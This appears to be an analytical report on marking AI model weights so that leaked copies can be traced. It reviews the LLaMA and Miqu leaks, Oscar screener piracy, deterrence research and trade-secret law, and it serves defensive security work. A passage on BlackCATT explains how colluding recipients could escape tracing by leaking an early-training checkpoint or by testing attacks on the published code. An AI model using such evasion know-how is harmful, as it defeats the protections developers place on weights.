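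A leaker may also deliberately leak someone else's copy, to harm that person or to avoid suspicion. The code protects quite well against forgery, because nobody can imitate a colleague's mark without knowing what it is, but it doesn't stop a leaker from taking the colleague's file. Marking even makes such a theft more attractive, since a stolen copy diverts suspicion better the more people trust the marks. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting each person's copy and telling recipients to report a lost device or suspicious login immediately.

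A match is therefore a strong reason to investigate the recipient, but on its own it is weak grounds for firing them. An innocent recipient would find it hard to prove that somebody else had used their account. The developer should decide what further evidence it will require before any leak happens, because afterwards it will be under pressure to name somebody quickly.

### When the developer could have made the evidence

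The accused may also reply that the developer planted the evidence. In an ordinary marking scheme, the developer creates every copy and keeps the record of who received each one, so it could publish an employee's copy itself and then pretend to discover the leak. Even an honest developer has trouble proving its case to an outsider, because it could have produced the leaked file itself.

A dishonest developer may be able to frame someone without publishing a copy itself. Charpentier and colleagues showed that, after a genuine leak, the developer could change the secret probabilities to raise a chosen person's score. In their simulation of a code with 1,000 positions, changing 20 to 30 per cent of the probabilities gave innocent recipients higher scores than the real culprits had originally had. A judge would see nothing odd in the altered probabilities, because they followed the same statistical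 pattern as the originals. The judge could expose the fraud by comparing the register with another recipient's copy, but would have to think to ask for one.

A developer can rule out this fraud by depositing an encrypted copy of its register with an independent party before it distributes any weights. The developer could not change the probabilities after that, but it could still publish someone's copy.

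*Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Schunter, 1996) introduced asymmetric schemes, which solve the larger problem by having the recipient help create the mark and keep part of it secret. The developer can put the mark in the file and recognise it after a leak, but never sees the complete marked copy beforehand. If the full mark later turns up in public, the developer cannot have made it alone.

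Tardos codes complicate this, because the symbols must follow probabilities that only the developer is allowed to know. In Charpentier and colleagues' solution, which they compare to a card trick, the developer prepares a set of encrypted cards for each position, each card hiding a 0 or a 1. If the secret probability of a 1 is 20 per cent, two cards in ten hide a 1. The recipient picks a card without knowing what the others hide, and the developer does not learn which card was picked. A further encryption step lets the developer insert the chosen symbols into the file without reading them.

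So that the developer can still find a suspect, the recipient next reveals part of the mark without knowing which positions the developer has asked for. The developer uses this part to list suspects and leaves the final decision to a judge. Charpentier and colleagues say their protocol is not yet a complete system.

Evidence from a marked copy can be strong enough to convince an arbiter without the suspect's cooperation. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation* (Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, 2000) describes a scheme in which the seller alone holds enough evidence to do this. The paper explains that in asymmetric schemes generally, the seller finds something in the leaked copy similar to a signature on the words "I redistributed", which only the identified buyer could have computed. Such evidence would be useful against a contractor abroad who refuses to answer questions. It would also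 help a developer convince its staff that it had dismissed the right person, without asking them to take its word for it.

Asymmetric marking suits outside recipients better than employees. It works only if the recipient has a secret that the developer cannot read. An outside laboratory can keep such a secret on its own computers, but an employee usually works on a machine that the employer owns and can search, so the employer could copy both the secret and the marked file. The method also cannot protect recipients from being blamed for a leak after a theft, because a thief who takes a recipient's copy gets the complete mark with it. Its designers had digital works such as films in mind, and inserting an encrypted mark into a terabyte of weights may be slow and expensive.

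BlackCATT does not attempt any of this, and it requires complete trust in the party that marks the copies. In EmbTracker too, the central server produces the marked copies and could leak one.

### What a mark adds to access logs

How much a mark contributes depends on what the developer would know without it. Suppose five engineers use one server and the weights on it appear online. With no other evidence, each engineer is equally likely to be the leaker, so a guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. A mark in the shared file can rule out people outside this group, but it cannot show which of the five leaked the weights.

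The access log may narrow the list much further. If only one of the five engineers transferred a terabyte out of the server that month, the developer has a suspect without using a mark. If three of them made authorised exports, the developer cannot tell from the log which export ended up online, but can tell if each one carries a separate mark. Marks also help when someone has deleted log entries, as skilled engineers with wide access might be able to do, but only if the developer stores the register of marks where those engineers cannot alter it.

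A developer with a small team on one server should probably spend first on complete, protected logs and on controls that prevent unrecorded copying. Marking each person's copy becomes worthwhile once staff have legitimate reasons to take their own copies.

The position is very different if the developer has sent the weights to 500 outside recipients. Its log shows 500 authorised downloads and nothing after that, because the developer cannot see what happens on the recipients' machines. A random guess would have a 0.2 per cent chance of being right. A readable mark could narrow the 500 recipients to one, which no record on the developer's own systems could do.

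With the invented figures from the start of this section, the mark would identify the right recipient in about 77 per cent of leaks. But if that recipient is a company where 20 people could reach the file, and nothing else distinguishes them, the chance of naming the right person is below 4 per cent. The developer would then need the company's access logs, and the company might not want to hand over records that prove the leak was its fault. The developer should therefore send the weights only if the company agrees to keep good logs and to let the developer inspect them after a leak.

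## Traceable copies that leaked anyway: LLaMA, Miqu and film screeners

Narrowing 500 recipients to one deters leaks only if recipients believe it will happen and mind being named. At least three times, someone has leaked files that could be traced or that their maker had watermarked. These leaks involved the language models LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024, and films sent to Oscar voters. In each case it matters whether the copy carried an individual mark, whether the recipient knew it did, whether anyone identified the leaker, and what penalty followed.

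### LLaMA: a personal link in the torrent

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could request the weights from 24 February if they accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta approved applicants case by case and emailed them a download link. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent that let anyone download the models. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* says the post appeared on Friday 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* says it appeared the day before.

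The torrent contained a clue to who had leaked the models. In *llama-dl*, the independent AI researcher Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn, described looking through the files that had arrived before his download finished. One was a download script that contained the leaker's own link. The link still worked and was almost 20 times faster than the torrent, so Presser announced it on Twitter. Meta shut it off about two hours later. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to another host, and the public could download them again.

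Reports differ on whether Meta had also marked the weights. Analytics India Magazine claimed that the leaker had left a unique identifier "in the leaked model", and that Meta used such codes to track down leakers. Presser mentioned only the link, and other evidence fits his account better. Meta's download script has a blank space for the link from the email, but it fetches files with the same names for everyone. Volunteers working on llama.cpp, a program for running the models on ordinary computers, also kept a shared list of checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. *Platform independent script to verify sha256 checksums* (KASR, 2023) contributed a tool that compares anyone's LLaMA files with the list. The list would be of little use if every approved researcher had received different weights.

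This evidence isn't conclusive. Many people who checked their files may have used the torrent, and their files would match each other even if Meta had marked every researcher's copy. Presser also found that the files from the link were identical to those in the torrent, but both came from the same recipient's access, so they would match either way. Most likely, every researcher received identical weights and only the link differed. If so, the leaker could have avoided identification by deleting the line of text containing the link, which would have left Meta with only a list of everyone it had approved.

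Presser thought the leaker had included the link by accident. The leaker must have known that Meta had sent them the link personally, but someone worried about being traced would presumably have checked the torrent for it. The leaker may not have thought about being traced, in which case the leak would be weak evidence of how people respond to a risk they have in mind, or they may have thought about it and not cared.

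It is also unclear whether Meta identified the person. In an interview transcript published by shawwn (2023), Presser said he would be shocked if Meta did not go through its list of links and find the one in the torrent, but he was guessing about Meta's system. Meta shut off the link, which shows that it had found the link, but not that it had looked up the recipient or confirmed that the recipient was the leaker.

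Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a user's copy of the model for copyright infringement, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but it defended its way of releasing models. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would not give up open research. In June the two senior members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta in a letter how many researchers it had approved, how it had tried to prevent a leak and what it had since done to track the model's spread. They did not ask what had happened to the leaker, and none of these accounts mentions a penalty. Meta may have penalized the leaker privately, but that would not have warned anyone else.

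Presser's conduct suggests that the threat of a penalty seemed small at the time. He knew that the link belonged to somebody else and wrote that using it might be illegal. He still published it and then hosted the whole set of models, both under his own name, so he was certain to be identified. He expected no consequences, reasoning that Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it pursued people for using something it advertised as open. The leaker may have reasoned the same way, although the leaker, unlike Presser, had approved access to lose.

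### Miqu: a watermark of an unknown kind

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on a smaller computer.

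Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the model was his company's. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. He said Mistral had trained the model so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

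This case appears very close to the one the proposal is meant for, in which a developer gives an early customer a watermarked model and someone at the customer publishes it. But Mensch did not describe the watermark, which may have identified only the model's owner and not the customer who received the copy.

Even if each customer's copy had a different mark, that may not be how Mistral identified the leaker. Unless each person at the customer had a separately marked copy, the mark would have led only to the company. But Mensch knew that an employee was responsible and even offered a motive, so Mistral probably learned this some other way, perhaps because the customer investigated or the employee confessed. With only a few customers to consider, Mistral might have found the right one just by asking.

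Mensch also did not say in his statement whether the employee knew about the watermark beforehand. If the employee did not know, the leak is not evidence that a disclosed watermark would have failed to deter it.

Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports any penalty. The customer may have dismissed the employee, or Mistral may have dropped the customer, without announcing it. Mensch commented publicly under the upload, but instead of asking for its removal, he joked that the poster "might consider attribution".

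Mistral could be lenient because the model was old, the company had by Mensch's account "distributed [it] quite openly", and the leak brought good publicity, with VentureBeat taking it as a sign that Mistral might soon match GPT-4. But other customers could read the joke too. Anyone who had seen Meta chase copies of its model and Mistral ask for credit would have had little reason to expect a serious penalty.

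### Carmine Caridi's tapes

Film studios have marked individual copies for much longer than AI developers have. Before the Oscars, they send copies of their films, called screeners, to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote on the awards. Some of these films have not yet reached cinemas.

For the 2004 awards, studios put hidden markers made by Technicolor on the Academy's screeners for the first time, according to Backstage's *FBI Arrests Man in Oscar Screener Case*. Each marker identified one tape, which studios could trace to the member who received it. That January, investigators working with Warner Bros. found *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River* online. The markers showed that both tapes had gone to Carmine Caridi, an actor who had belonged to the Academy for about 22 years.

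Caridi had been sending the films to Russell Sprague, a man in Illinois, and had not put them online himself. U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) reports that the FBI found he had sent about 60 films a year for at least three years. Agents searched Sprague's home and seized hundreds of screeners and copying equipment. Investigators had used the markers to identify Caridi as the authorised recipient, then found Sprague, who made the copies, through ordinary police work.

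The penalties were public and heavy. Caridi admitted to the FBI that he had passed on the tapes, and the Academy's 42-member board voted unanimously to expel him (Los Angeles Times, *Academy ousts actor involved in 'screener' flap*). Warner Bros. and Columbia Pictures sued both men. Caridi did not respond to the Warner Bros. suit, and in November 2004 a judge ordered him to pay the company $300,000, the maximum for two films. Warner Bros. said it hoped the award would deter others (*Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners*, 2004). Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement. He had copied and distributed more than 200 screeners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty* (2004).

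Once the films had leaked, the mark worked about as well as a developer could hope. It was readable and matched a single copy, which had gone to one person at a known address. But the threat of identification had not stopped Caridi, possibly because he did not know about it. He had signed an agreement not to pass the films on, but neither the FBI's announcement nor the studio's mentions whether anyone had told members about the new markers.

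Caridi had also been sending films to Sprague for at least two years before the markers existed, without being caught. In The A.V. Club's *The only person ever ousted from the Academy opens up*, he said he had copied screeners for family and for people who could not afford them. "Everybody does it, OK?" he said. The markers made him much more likely to be caught, but his experience gave him little reason to expect it. An AI developer that starts marking copies after years of handing out identical ones will have recipients in the same position, and will need to tell them plainly what has changed.

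Later recipients could have known what happened to Caridi, and some leaked anyway. In 2011 a member of the Screen Actors Guild uploaded his copy of *The King's Speech*. Investigators traced him and found he had uploaded four other films, according to IBTimes UK's *Internet piracy party season strikes again with latest Oscars movies leaked online*. In December 2015, watermarks on a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* led the FBI to an executive's office at a production company, according to TechCentral. The watermarks alone could not identify who in the office had copied the disc.

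### Whether screener leaks fell after marking began

Andy Baio, a former chief technology officer of Kickstarter, has tracked leaks of Oscar-nominated films since 2003. By 2012 his spreadsheet covered 310 films, according to Silicon Florist (2012). His figures make it possible to check whether leaks fell after studios started marking screeners.

The table combines several reports of his data. The earliest figures and those for 2015 are from Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* (2015). /Film's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before* covers 2010, and *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* covers 2011. The counts for 2007 and 2019 are from TorrentFreak's *Oscars Screener Leaks Drop to All-Time Low*, and the last two rows are from its *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*.

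| Year of the awards | Leaked screeners of nominated films |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 89% |
| 2004 (first year of hidden markers) | 89% |
| 2007 | 29 films, the highest number |
| 2010 | 14 of 34 films (41%) |
| 2011 | 38% |
| 2015 | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 films |
| 2021 | under 10% |
| 2022 | 3 films |

Only the large changes in these figures mean much, because some figures are shares and others are counts, and some stop at the day of the nominations while others run to Oscar night several weeks later.

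Screener leaks did not fall when marking began. The share that leaked was the same in 2004 as in 2003, and the number of leaks peaked in 2007, three years after the Academy expelled Caridi. Leaks clearly dropped around 2010. In 2012 Baio wrote that, after three years of declines, the studios' trade body seemed to be succeeding against them.

If marking caused the drop, it took about six years to do so, perhaps because recipients needed to see several prosecutions before they believed in the risk. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* argued that watermarking and the prosecution of members had "almost certainly contributed" to the drop. A year earlier, however, /Film had seen no sign that studios were getting better at policing or intimidating members.

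Changes in how studios release films offer another explanation. A pirate has no use for a screener when a better copy, such as one taken from a retail disc, is already online. By nomination day in 2011, 38 per cent of the nominated films had leaked as screeners, but 66 per cent were available in high quality from some source. The next year 92 per cent were available as high-quality copies of DVDs or Blu-rays, and Baio, quoted by Boing Boing (2012), remarked that the studios had "won the battle and lost the war". More than half of the films nominated in 2022 had premiered on a streaming service, where pirates could usually copy them on the day of release.

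The number of leaked screeners could therefore have fallen because people had less reason to leak them, even if nobody was more afraid of being caught. This explanation would not apply to closed model weights, which the public cannot buy. Leaking them is more like leaking a screener before the film comes out, when it may be the only good copy and the temptation to leak it is greatest. *The Power of the Dog*, for example, leaked as a screener in September 2021, more than two months before its release on Netflix.

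The pirates' circumstances also changed. Hive-CM8, the group behind most screener leaks in the years before 2019, lost its website and email, and with them its contacts. Another group, EVO, complained that the protection on one disc had made it "a nightmare to crack". In 2021 the Academy replaced discs with online viewing. According to Akamai, which helped build the new system, each viewer's stream has a unique watermark. But EVO called digital screeners "easy to leak" in TorrentFreak's *Are Pirated Movie Screeners Off Limits Since the EVO Bust?*, and it released more screeners than any other source in 2020 and 2021.

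EVO's releases stopped in 2022, and Portuguese police arrested its suspected leader. No awards screeners leaked before the 2023 Oscars, according to TorrentFreak's *Police Confirm FBI-Assisted Takedown of Piracy Release Group EVO*. The head of an anti-piracy alliance of film companies, which had given the police information about EVO, said he would like to think that the arrest had deterred others, though he had an interest in that conclusion. The arrest also removed the most productive source of screener leaks, so the number would have fallen even if nobody else had been deterred. TorrentFreak reported that two more screeners appeared online around early 2025, including one of the Oscar-nominated film *September 5*.

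Baio's counts are also an imperfect test of marking because they include leaks by people who were never authorised to have the film. Discs went through a huge mailing operation where others could steal them, and EVO had obtained access to an account with three screeners on it. The mark on a stolen copy identifies the authorised recipient, so it does little to deter the thief.

Second, studios did not mark every screener. Bryan Ellenburg, a security consultant to the trade group MESA, tracked 48 prominent titles in one awards season. Studios had sent 17 of them by ordinary post, so he inferred that those had no forensic watermark. A marked disc could cost well over $20, including shipping. Comparing leaks of marked and unmarked films in the same season would be a better test than comparing years, because both groups would face the same pirates and have similar release dates. But studios might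 have marked the films they most expected people to steal, which would make marking look less effective than it was.

### Counting only the failures

A list of leaks leaves out anyone whom a mark deterred, so it can't show what share of potential leakers went ahead. If an approved researcher considered publishing LLaMA but decided against it because the download link was personal, nobody recorded that decision. The Danish DNA study avoided this problem by following all the men in its sample, including those who committed no further crimes.

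Even a very effective deterrent is likely to fail at least once if enough people have copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives its weights to 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them. About ten will leak, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. If marking the copies cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, it prevents about nine leaks in ten, but the chance of at least one is still 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Outsiders would probably see a leak with or without marking, and conclude that marking had failed.

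Since one leak is enough, the same reduction is far more useful in a small group. With ten recipients, it lowers the chance of a leak from just under 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Meta might have gained more by approving fewer people than by marking their copies, though this would have prevented some of the research it wanted to encourage.

The LLaMA leak shows that traceability was not enough when recipients knew of no penalty for leaking. The Miqu leak is weaker evidence for this, because its watermark may not have distinguished one customer from another. Neither case shows what would have happened if the developer had explained the mark to each recipient and already punished someone for leaking. The Caridi case doesn't either, since the studios made an example of him only after his tapes had leaked.

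The leakers may not have known they could be traced, may not have believed it, or may have expected no consequences. A developer could warn recipients that their copies are traceable, and convince those who doubt it by demonstrating that it can read the mark. To persuade recipients who expect no consequences, it has to penalise a leaker, or at least commit publicly to doing so. A developer that traces a leak but keeps the outcome private gives up its best chance to persuade the remaining recipients.

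A single developer will struggle to learn from its own record whether marking works, because even ten years without a leak would be only weak evidence that the marks had deterred anyone. If ten recipients each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year, a developer that marks nothing still has a 37 per cent chance of going ten years without a leak (0.99¹⁰⁰).

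## How marking changes an insider's decision

A developer may learn little from its own record, but it can work out which insiders a mark should deter by looking at the choice they face. Someone tempted to leak compares what the leak would bring them with what it would cost if the developer identified them. They refrain if

perceived risk × loss if identified > benefit

In Becker's model, an insider who is indifferent to risk refrains from leaking when the chance that the developer will identify them, multiplied by the loss they expect to follow, exceeds the benefit. The loss includes every consequence the insider expects, from dismissal to prison, and the benefit is whatever they want from the leak. A cautious insider would refrain at a slightly lower chance of being identified.

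### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Access logs alone identify the leaker in 30 per cent of leaks. A per-recipient mark identifies the leaker in half of the remaining 70 per cent, which brings the total to 65 per cent. A leak is worth 40 to the insider, who loses 100 if identified.

Without the mark, the insider's expected loss is 30 (0.30 × 100), which is less than 40, so they leak. With the mark, it is 65, so they do not leak.

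Dividing the benefit by the loss gives the risk of identification above which this insider would not leak, which is 40 per cent. The mark changes the decision only for insiders whose threshold lies between 30 and 65 per cent. The logs alone would deter this insider if the leak were worth 20, and even the mark would not deter them if it were worth 70. The effect of marking depends on how many insiders have thresholds in that range, which nobody has measured.

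A heavier penalty could also deter this insider. With logs alone, the loss would have to rise from 100 to more than 133 (40 / 0.30). It would have to reach about 217 (65 / 0.30) to deter everyone the mark deters. A developer has little room to increase the penalty that much.

Risk and loss may also be harder to separate than the rule suggests. In an experiment reported in *Does the Severity of Sanctions Influence Learning about Enforcement Policy?* (Friehe, Langenbach and Mungan, 2023), people learned from experience how likely they were to be caught, and the severity of the punishment influenced how they revised their estimates of that risk. A developer that raises the penalty for leaking may therefore also change how likely insiders think they are to be caught, in a direction it did not intend.

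### When the mark makes no difference

Even certain identification will not stop an insider who values the leak at 110 and would lose 100 by being identified. People who do not mind being named are the clearest example of insiders with more to gain than to lose.

The mark also adds nothing if the leaked copy never surfaces, because the developer has no file to examine. If the insider expects the copy to surface with probability s, the mark adds 35 × s points to the perceived risk. In the example, the total perceived risk passes 40 per cent only if s is above about 29 per cent (10 / 35).

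An insider who does not know about the mark still puts the risk of being identified at 30 per cent, and leaks the weights. The developer then has a 65 per cent chance of identifying them, but the weights are already public.

The mark also makes no difference to an insider who overestimates the chance that the logs would expose them. An insider who puts that chance at 70 per cent was already refraining from leaking without the mark.

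### How people estimate the risk

A real increase in risk often doesn't change how much risk people perceive. *Consequences of legal risk communication for sanction perception updating and white-collar criminality* (Pickett, Loughran and Bushway, 2016) describes a survey by Gary Kleck and colleagues in 54 large American counties. The survey found no association between actual punishment levels and residents' perceptions of them, possibly because the authorities make almost no effort to tell people what the levels are.

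Pickett and colleagues tested what happens when somebody does tell them. They surveyed 878 American adults and gave slightly more than a third of them FBI figures on how often police make an arrest. The figures ranged from 13 in 100 burglaries to 33 in 100 cases of embezzlement. Everyone then estimated their chance of being caught in three imaginary situations:

| Offence | Not given the figures | Given the figures |
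|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 51% | 41% |
| Tax fraud | 62% | 56% |
| Insurance fraud | 47% | 40% |

People who saw the figures lowered their estimates, especially if the figures surprised them. Their unemployment forecasts did not change, which suggests that they had understood the information and were not just echoing low numbers. People who perceived less risk were more willing to commit the crimes, although the figures had no significant overall effect on willingness.

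About 65 per cent of these respondents had a degree, so they resemble AI staff more than the young men in the Danish DNA study do. But they all overestimated the risk at first, so the experiment shows only that people lower their estimate when told the risk is smaller. A developer announcing a mark needs its staff to raise their estimate of the risk. Pickett and colleagues cite evidence that people revise their estimates equally in both directions after personal experience of crime and arrest, but this may not hold for an announcement.

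The experiment also suggests that publishing a mark's true success rate can backfire. Suppose an insider values a leak at 70 and being identified at a loss of 100. If they believe the mark raises the risk of identification to 80 per cent, they refrain, because the expected loss of 80 exceeds the gain. If the developer then publishes the true rate and the insider lowers their estimate to 65 per cent, the expected loss falls to 65 and they leak. A developer should not exaggerate what its mark can do, since one untraced leak would expose the claim, but it has no duty to publish the failure rate.

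Better-educated respondents gave lower estimates of the chance of arrest, by about three to four points for each step on a five-step education scale. Engineers might therefore think they are less likely to be caught than other people think they themselves are. But the same respondents also gave lower estimates of the chance that unemployment would rise, so they may just tend to choose lower numbers.

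Personal experience also changes beliefs, but slowly. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, found that young offenders raised their estimates of the risk of arrest only slightly after being arrested. Most insiders will never have been caught leaking, so they will have to rely on what the developer tells them and what they hear about other leakers.

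Even people who raise their estimate of the risk of being caught may not behave differently. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Deterrence Research is a Selling Point for Juvenile Justice Community Programs* reported research in which serious juvenile offenders who had seen little risk of arrest did not offend less when their estimate rose. This fits a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster, quoted in Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), that risks below about 30 per cent have little or no effect. If so, raising the risk from 30 to 65 per cent would deter far more than raising it from 5 to 15.

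In a study of taxpayers by Steven Klepper and Daniel Nagin, summarised by Pickett and colleagues, however, people were more honest when they saw some risk of prosecution than when they saw none, but further increases in that risk made no difference. If insiders respond to risk as these taxpayers did, ordinary access logs may already provide most of the deterrence available. Tax evasion is more like copying a file than juvenile street crime is, but the study concerned the risk of prosecution, while a mark affects the risk of identification.

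People's belief that they will be caught also fades without evidence to support it. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown that reduced drunk driving until drivers noticed that the police still caught few people. A recipient who signs a warning about the mark on their first day may no longer think about it three years later, so the developer should repeat the warning whenever it issues a new copy.

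### When the risk is uncertain

Two insiders may both estimate the risk at 30 per cent, one after studying how the mark works and the other by guessing. Researchers call the guess ambiguous because the person who made it would not be surprised if the true figure were 5 or 60 per cent. Under the rule at the start of this section, only the average estimate counts, so ambiguity should not affect the decision, though in some studies it has.

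Jeff Casey and John Scholz asked students about evading tax. Vague information about the chance of detection made them more honest than precise information did when the chance was around 10 per cent, but less honest when it was around 90 per cent. A vague risk of around 10 per cent could turn out to be much higher but not much lower, and the reverse is true at around 90 per cent.

Thomas Loughran and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2011 among serious young offenders. Ambiguity deterred some crimes when the offenders thought the risk was low, and the effect reversed when they thought it was high. According to Pickett and colleagues, ambiguity deterred offences that people commit with no one around, such as theft. Copying a file at a desk also fits that description. But Loughran's team did not measure ambiguity directly; they inferred it from how much each person's risk estimates varied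 between similar crimes.

Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car travelling at 76, 82 or 86 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 70. After each video, the drivers estimated the chance of a ticket, rated on a six-point scale how sure they were, and said how likely they would be to drive that fast.

Among drivers who put the chance of a ticket at 18 per cent or less, each step towards being unsure of that chance went with a fall of 3.4 percentage points in how likely they said they were to speed. Above 18 per cent, the fall was only about 0.9 points. By Barnum and Nagin's own estimates, the effect shrinks almost to nothing but does not change sign, though they describe this as a reversal. Across all the drivers, being unsure mattered at most half as much as the chance of a ticket or the danger of the speed.

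Pickett and colleagues found no deterrent effect of ambiguity in their white-collar scenarios. For tax fraud, people who were less sure of the risk were more willing to offend.

The evidence gives a developer a weak reason to keep the details vague if its mark rarely works, and no reason if it usually works. In the worked example, vagueness could weaken deterrence. An insider who is certain that the risk is 65 per cent refrains, but one who thinks it could be anywhere from 35 to 95 per cent may leak in the hope that it is below 40 per cent, the highest risk they will accept.

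### Whether uncertainty deters colluders

Under the scheme in *BlackCATT*, recipients who combine their copies, then prune and retrain the combined model, can sometimes escape tracing. The paper argues that the scheme still deters them because they cannot reliably estimate their chance of detection, but it does not test this claim on people.

Colluders can act on a guess instead of a reliable estimate, and confident engineers may guess too low. The studies of drivers and taxpayers also suggest that uncertainty deters mainly when people think the risk is small, and those people may not have been deterred much to begin with.

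Colluders may also be able to estimate fairly well how often tracing would fail. The *BlackCATT* researchers have published their code, so a group could mark its own model, attack it and count the failures. Colluders could also learn from the paper that leaking a version from early in training can make them harder to identify. In one test, two participants leaked such a version, and the investigator checked it with the final set of secret images. The investigator missed both participants in 72 per cent of cases, compared with none when they leaked the final version. The early version was only about one percentage point less accurate.

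If a developer tries to convince doubters by letting staff alter a copy and then showing that it can still read the mark, each demonstration also helps staff work out which alterations would remove the mark. The developer could instead have an outside expert attack a copy once and announce only whether the mark survived.

According to the paper, researchers in this field often treat a 50 per cent chance of escape as enough to deter colluders. A 50 per cent risk of losing 100 is an expected loss of 50, which would deter the insider in the worked example, who would gain 40 from the leak, but not someone who would gain 60. No single miss rate is low enough to deter everyone, because people differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

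Collusion carries a risk that the technical papers leave out: an accomplice may talk. Suppose two recipients can erase the mark, so that the risk from the logs and the mark falls back to 30 per cent, and each has a 20 per cent chance of confessing or being overheard. Each then faces a total risk of 44 per cent (1 − 0.70 × 0.80), which is still enough to deter the insider in the example. A mark that two recipients could defeat together can therefore still deter a leaker, because it forces them to find an accomplice.

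### What an identified insider stands to lose

The loss of 100 in the example is an average over several possible penalties. Suppose dismissal and career damage would be a loss of 70 to an employee, a court penalty would add 60, and the employee thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the case will go to court. The expected loss is then 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 100.

Dismissal is the quickest penalty and the only one the developer fully controls. Employees with shares they have not yet received lose the most from it. Spreading pay over several years increases this loss without threatening anyone, and Tyler notes that in workplaces rewards influence people more than sanctions do.

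Being shut out of the field could hurt a leaker more than losing the job. Few companies train frontier models, and each has its own weights to protect, so they might all refuse to hire a known leaker. A leaker with savings, or with admirers at a company that publishes its models openly, would have less to fear.

A developer can also sue for its losses, which might run to billions of dollars. But an engineer can lose only what they own and some of what they will earn, so a claim larger than that doesn't add to the deterrent.

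The leaker's purpose matters most in criminal law. The main American statute on trade secret theft, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, has one section for thieves who intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Another section applies when the thief intends an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and intends or knows that the theft will harm the owner.

Selling weights to a rival easily fits the second of these sections, but publishing them for free fits less easily. The leaker could claim that he wanted nobody to profit. A prosecutor could reply that the leaker wanted companies and researchers to have a valuable model without paying for it, which is an economic benefit to them. The prosecutor might also use the espionage section, since anyone who publishes weights must expect foreign governments to download them, but a court might require more than that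 general expectation.

Civil law is better suited than criminal law to leaks published for free. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue someone who discloses a trade secret without consent and in breach of a duty to keep it secret, whether or not the disclosure was meant to profit anyone. An insider who receives the weights has usually signed a confidentiality agreement as well.

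Doubt about the criminal law changes the employee's calculation only modestly. If the chance of a court penalty falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the loss if identified falls from 100 to 76 (70 + 0.1 × 60). With the mark, the expected loss is still about 49, and the employee refrains. A contractor abroad who would lose only 10 from dismissal faces a total loss of 16, so even certain identification would not outweigh a benefit of 40.

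### The Ding, Li and Alfozan cases

Insiders can get some idea of what might happen to them from recent cases against AI engineers, although the three best-known cases are at different legal stages and none involves published weights.

Only the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google employee who stole AI secrets on behalf of China, has produced a conviction. Police arrested him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him almost two years later, in January 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

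Elon Musk's company xAI has sued its former employee Xuechen Li. According to SC Media's opinion column *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, xAI claims that Li downloaded proprietary material about its Grok models and left for a competitor, and he allegedly deleted logs to hide what he had done. These claims are unproven. If Li did delete logs, the case illustrates why a developer might want evidence inside the file as well as on its own systems.

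Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026 and charged him with planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. No court has yet decided the charge. The complaint, as quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026), alleges that someone installed the recorder, concealed in toilet paper, behind a television around 28 September. Staff found it about two days later.

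NDTV adds that, according to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A member of the Saudi royal family he was often in touch with had also tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

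OpenAI also said it used its own AI models to work out who planted the recorder. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and door records or camera footage may have identified the person instead. Either way, the company had a suspect within days without relying on a mark, which shows that ordinary investigation can identify a suspect quickly when the evidence is inside the building.

An insider who wanted to sell weights or take them abroad could learn from these cases that companies sue and prosecutors bring charges. Someone planning to publish weights for free would learn less from them, because the closest precedents are still the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, and nobody announced a penalty for either.

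### How the decision differs between insiders

The table applies the worked example to five kinds of insider, again with invented numbers. The leak is worth 40 to each, and only the loss and the chance that the copy surfaces vary.

| Insider | Loss if identified | Chance the copy surfaces | Expected loss, logs alone | Expected loss, with mark | Choice with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
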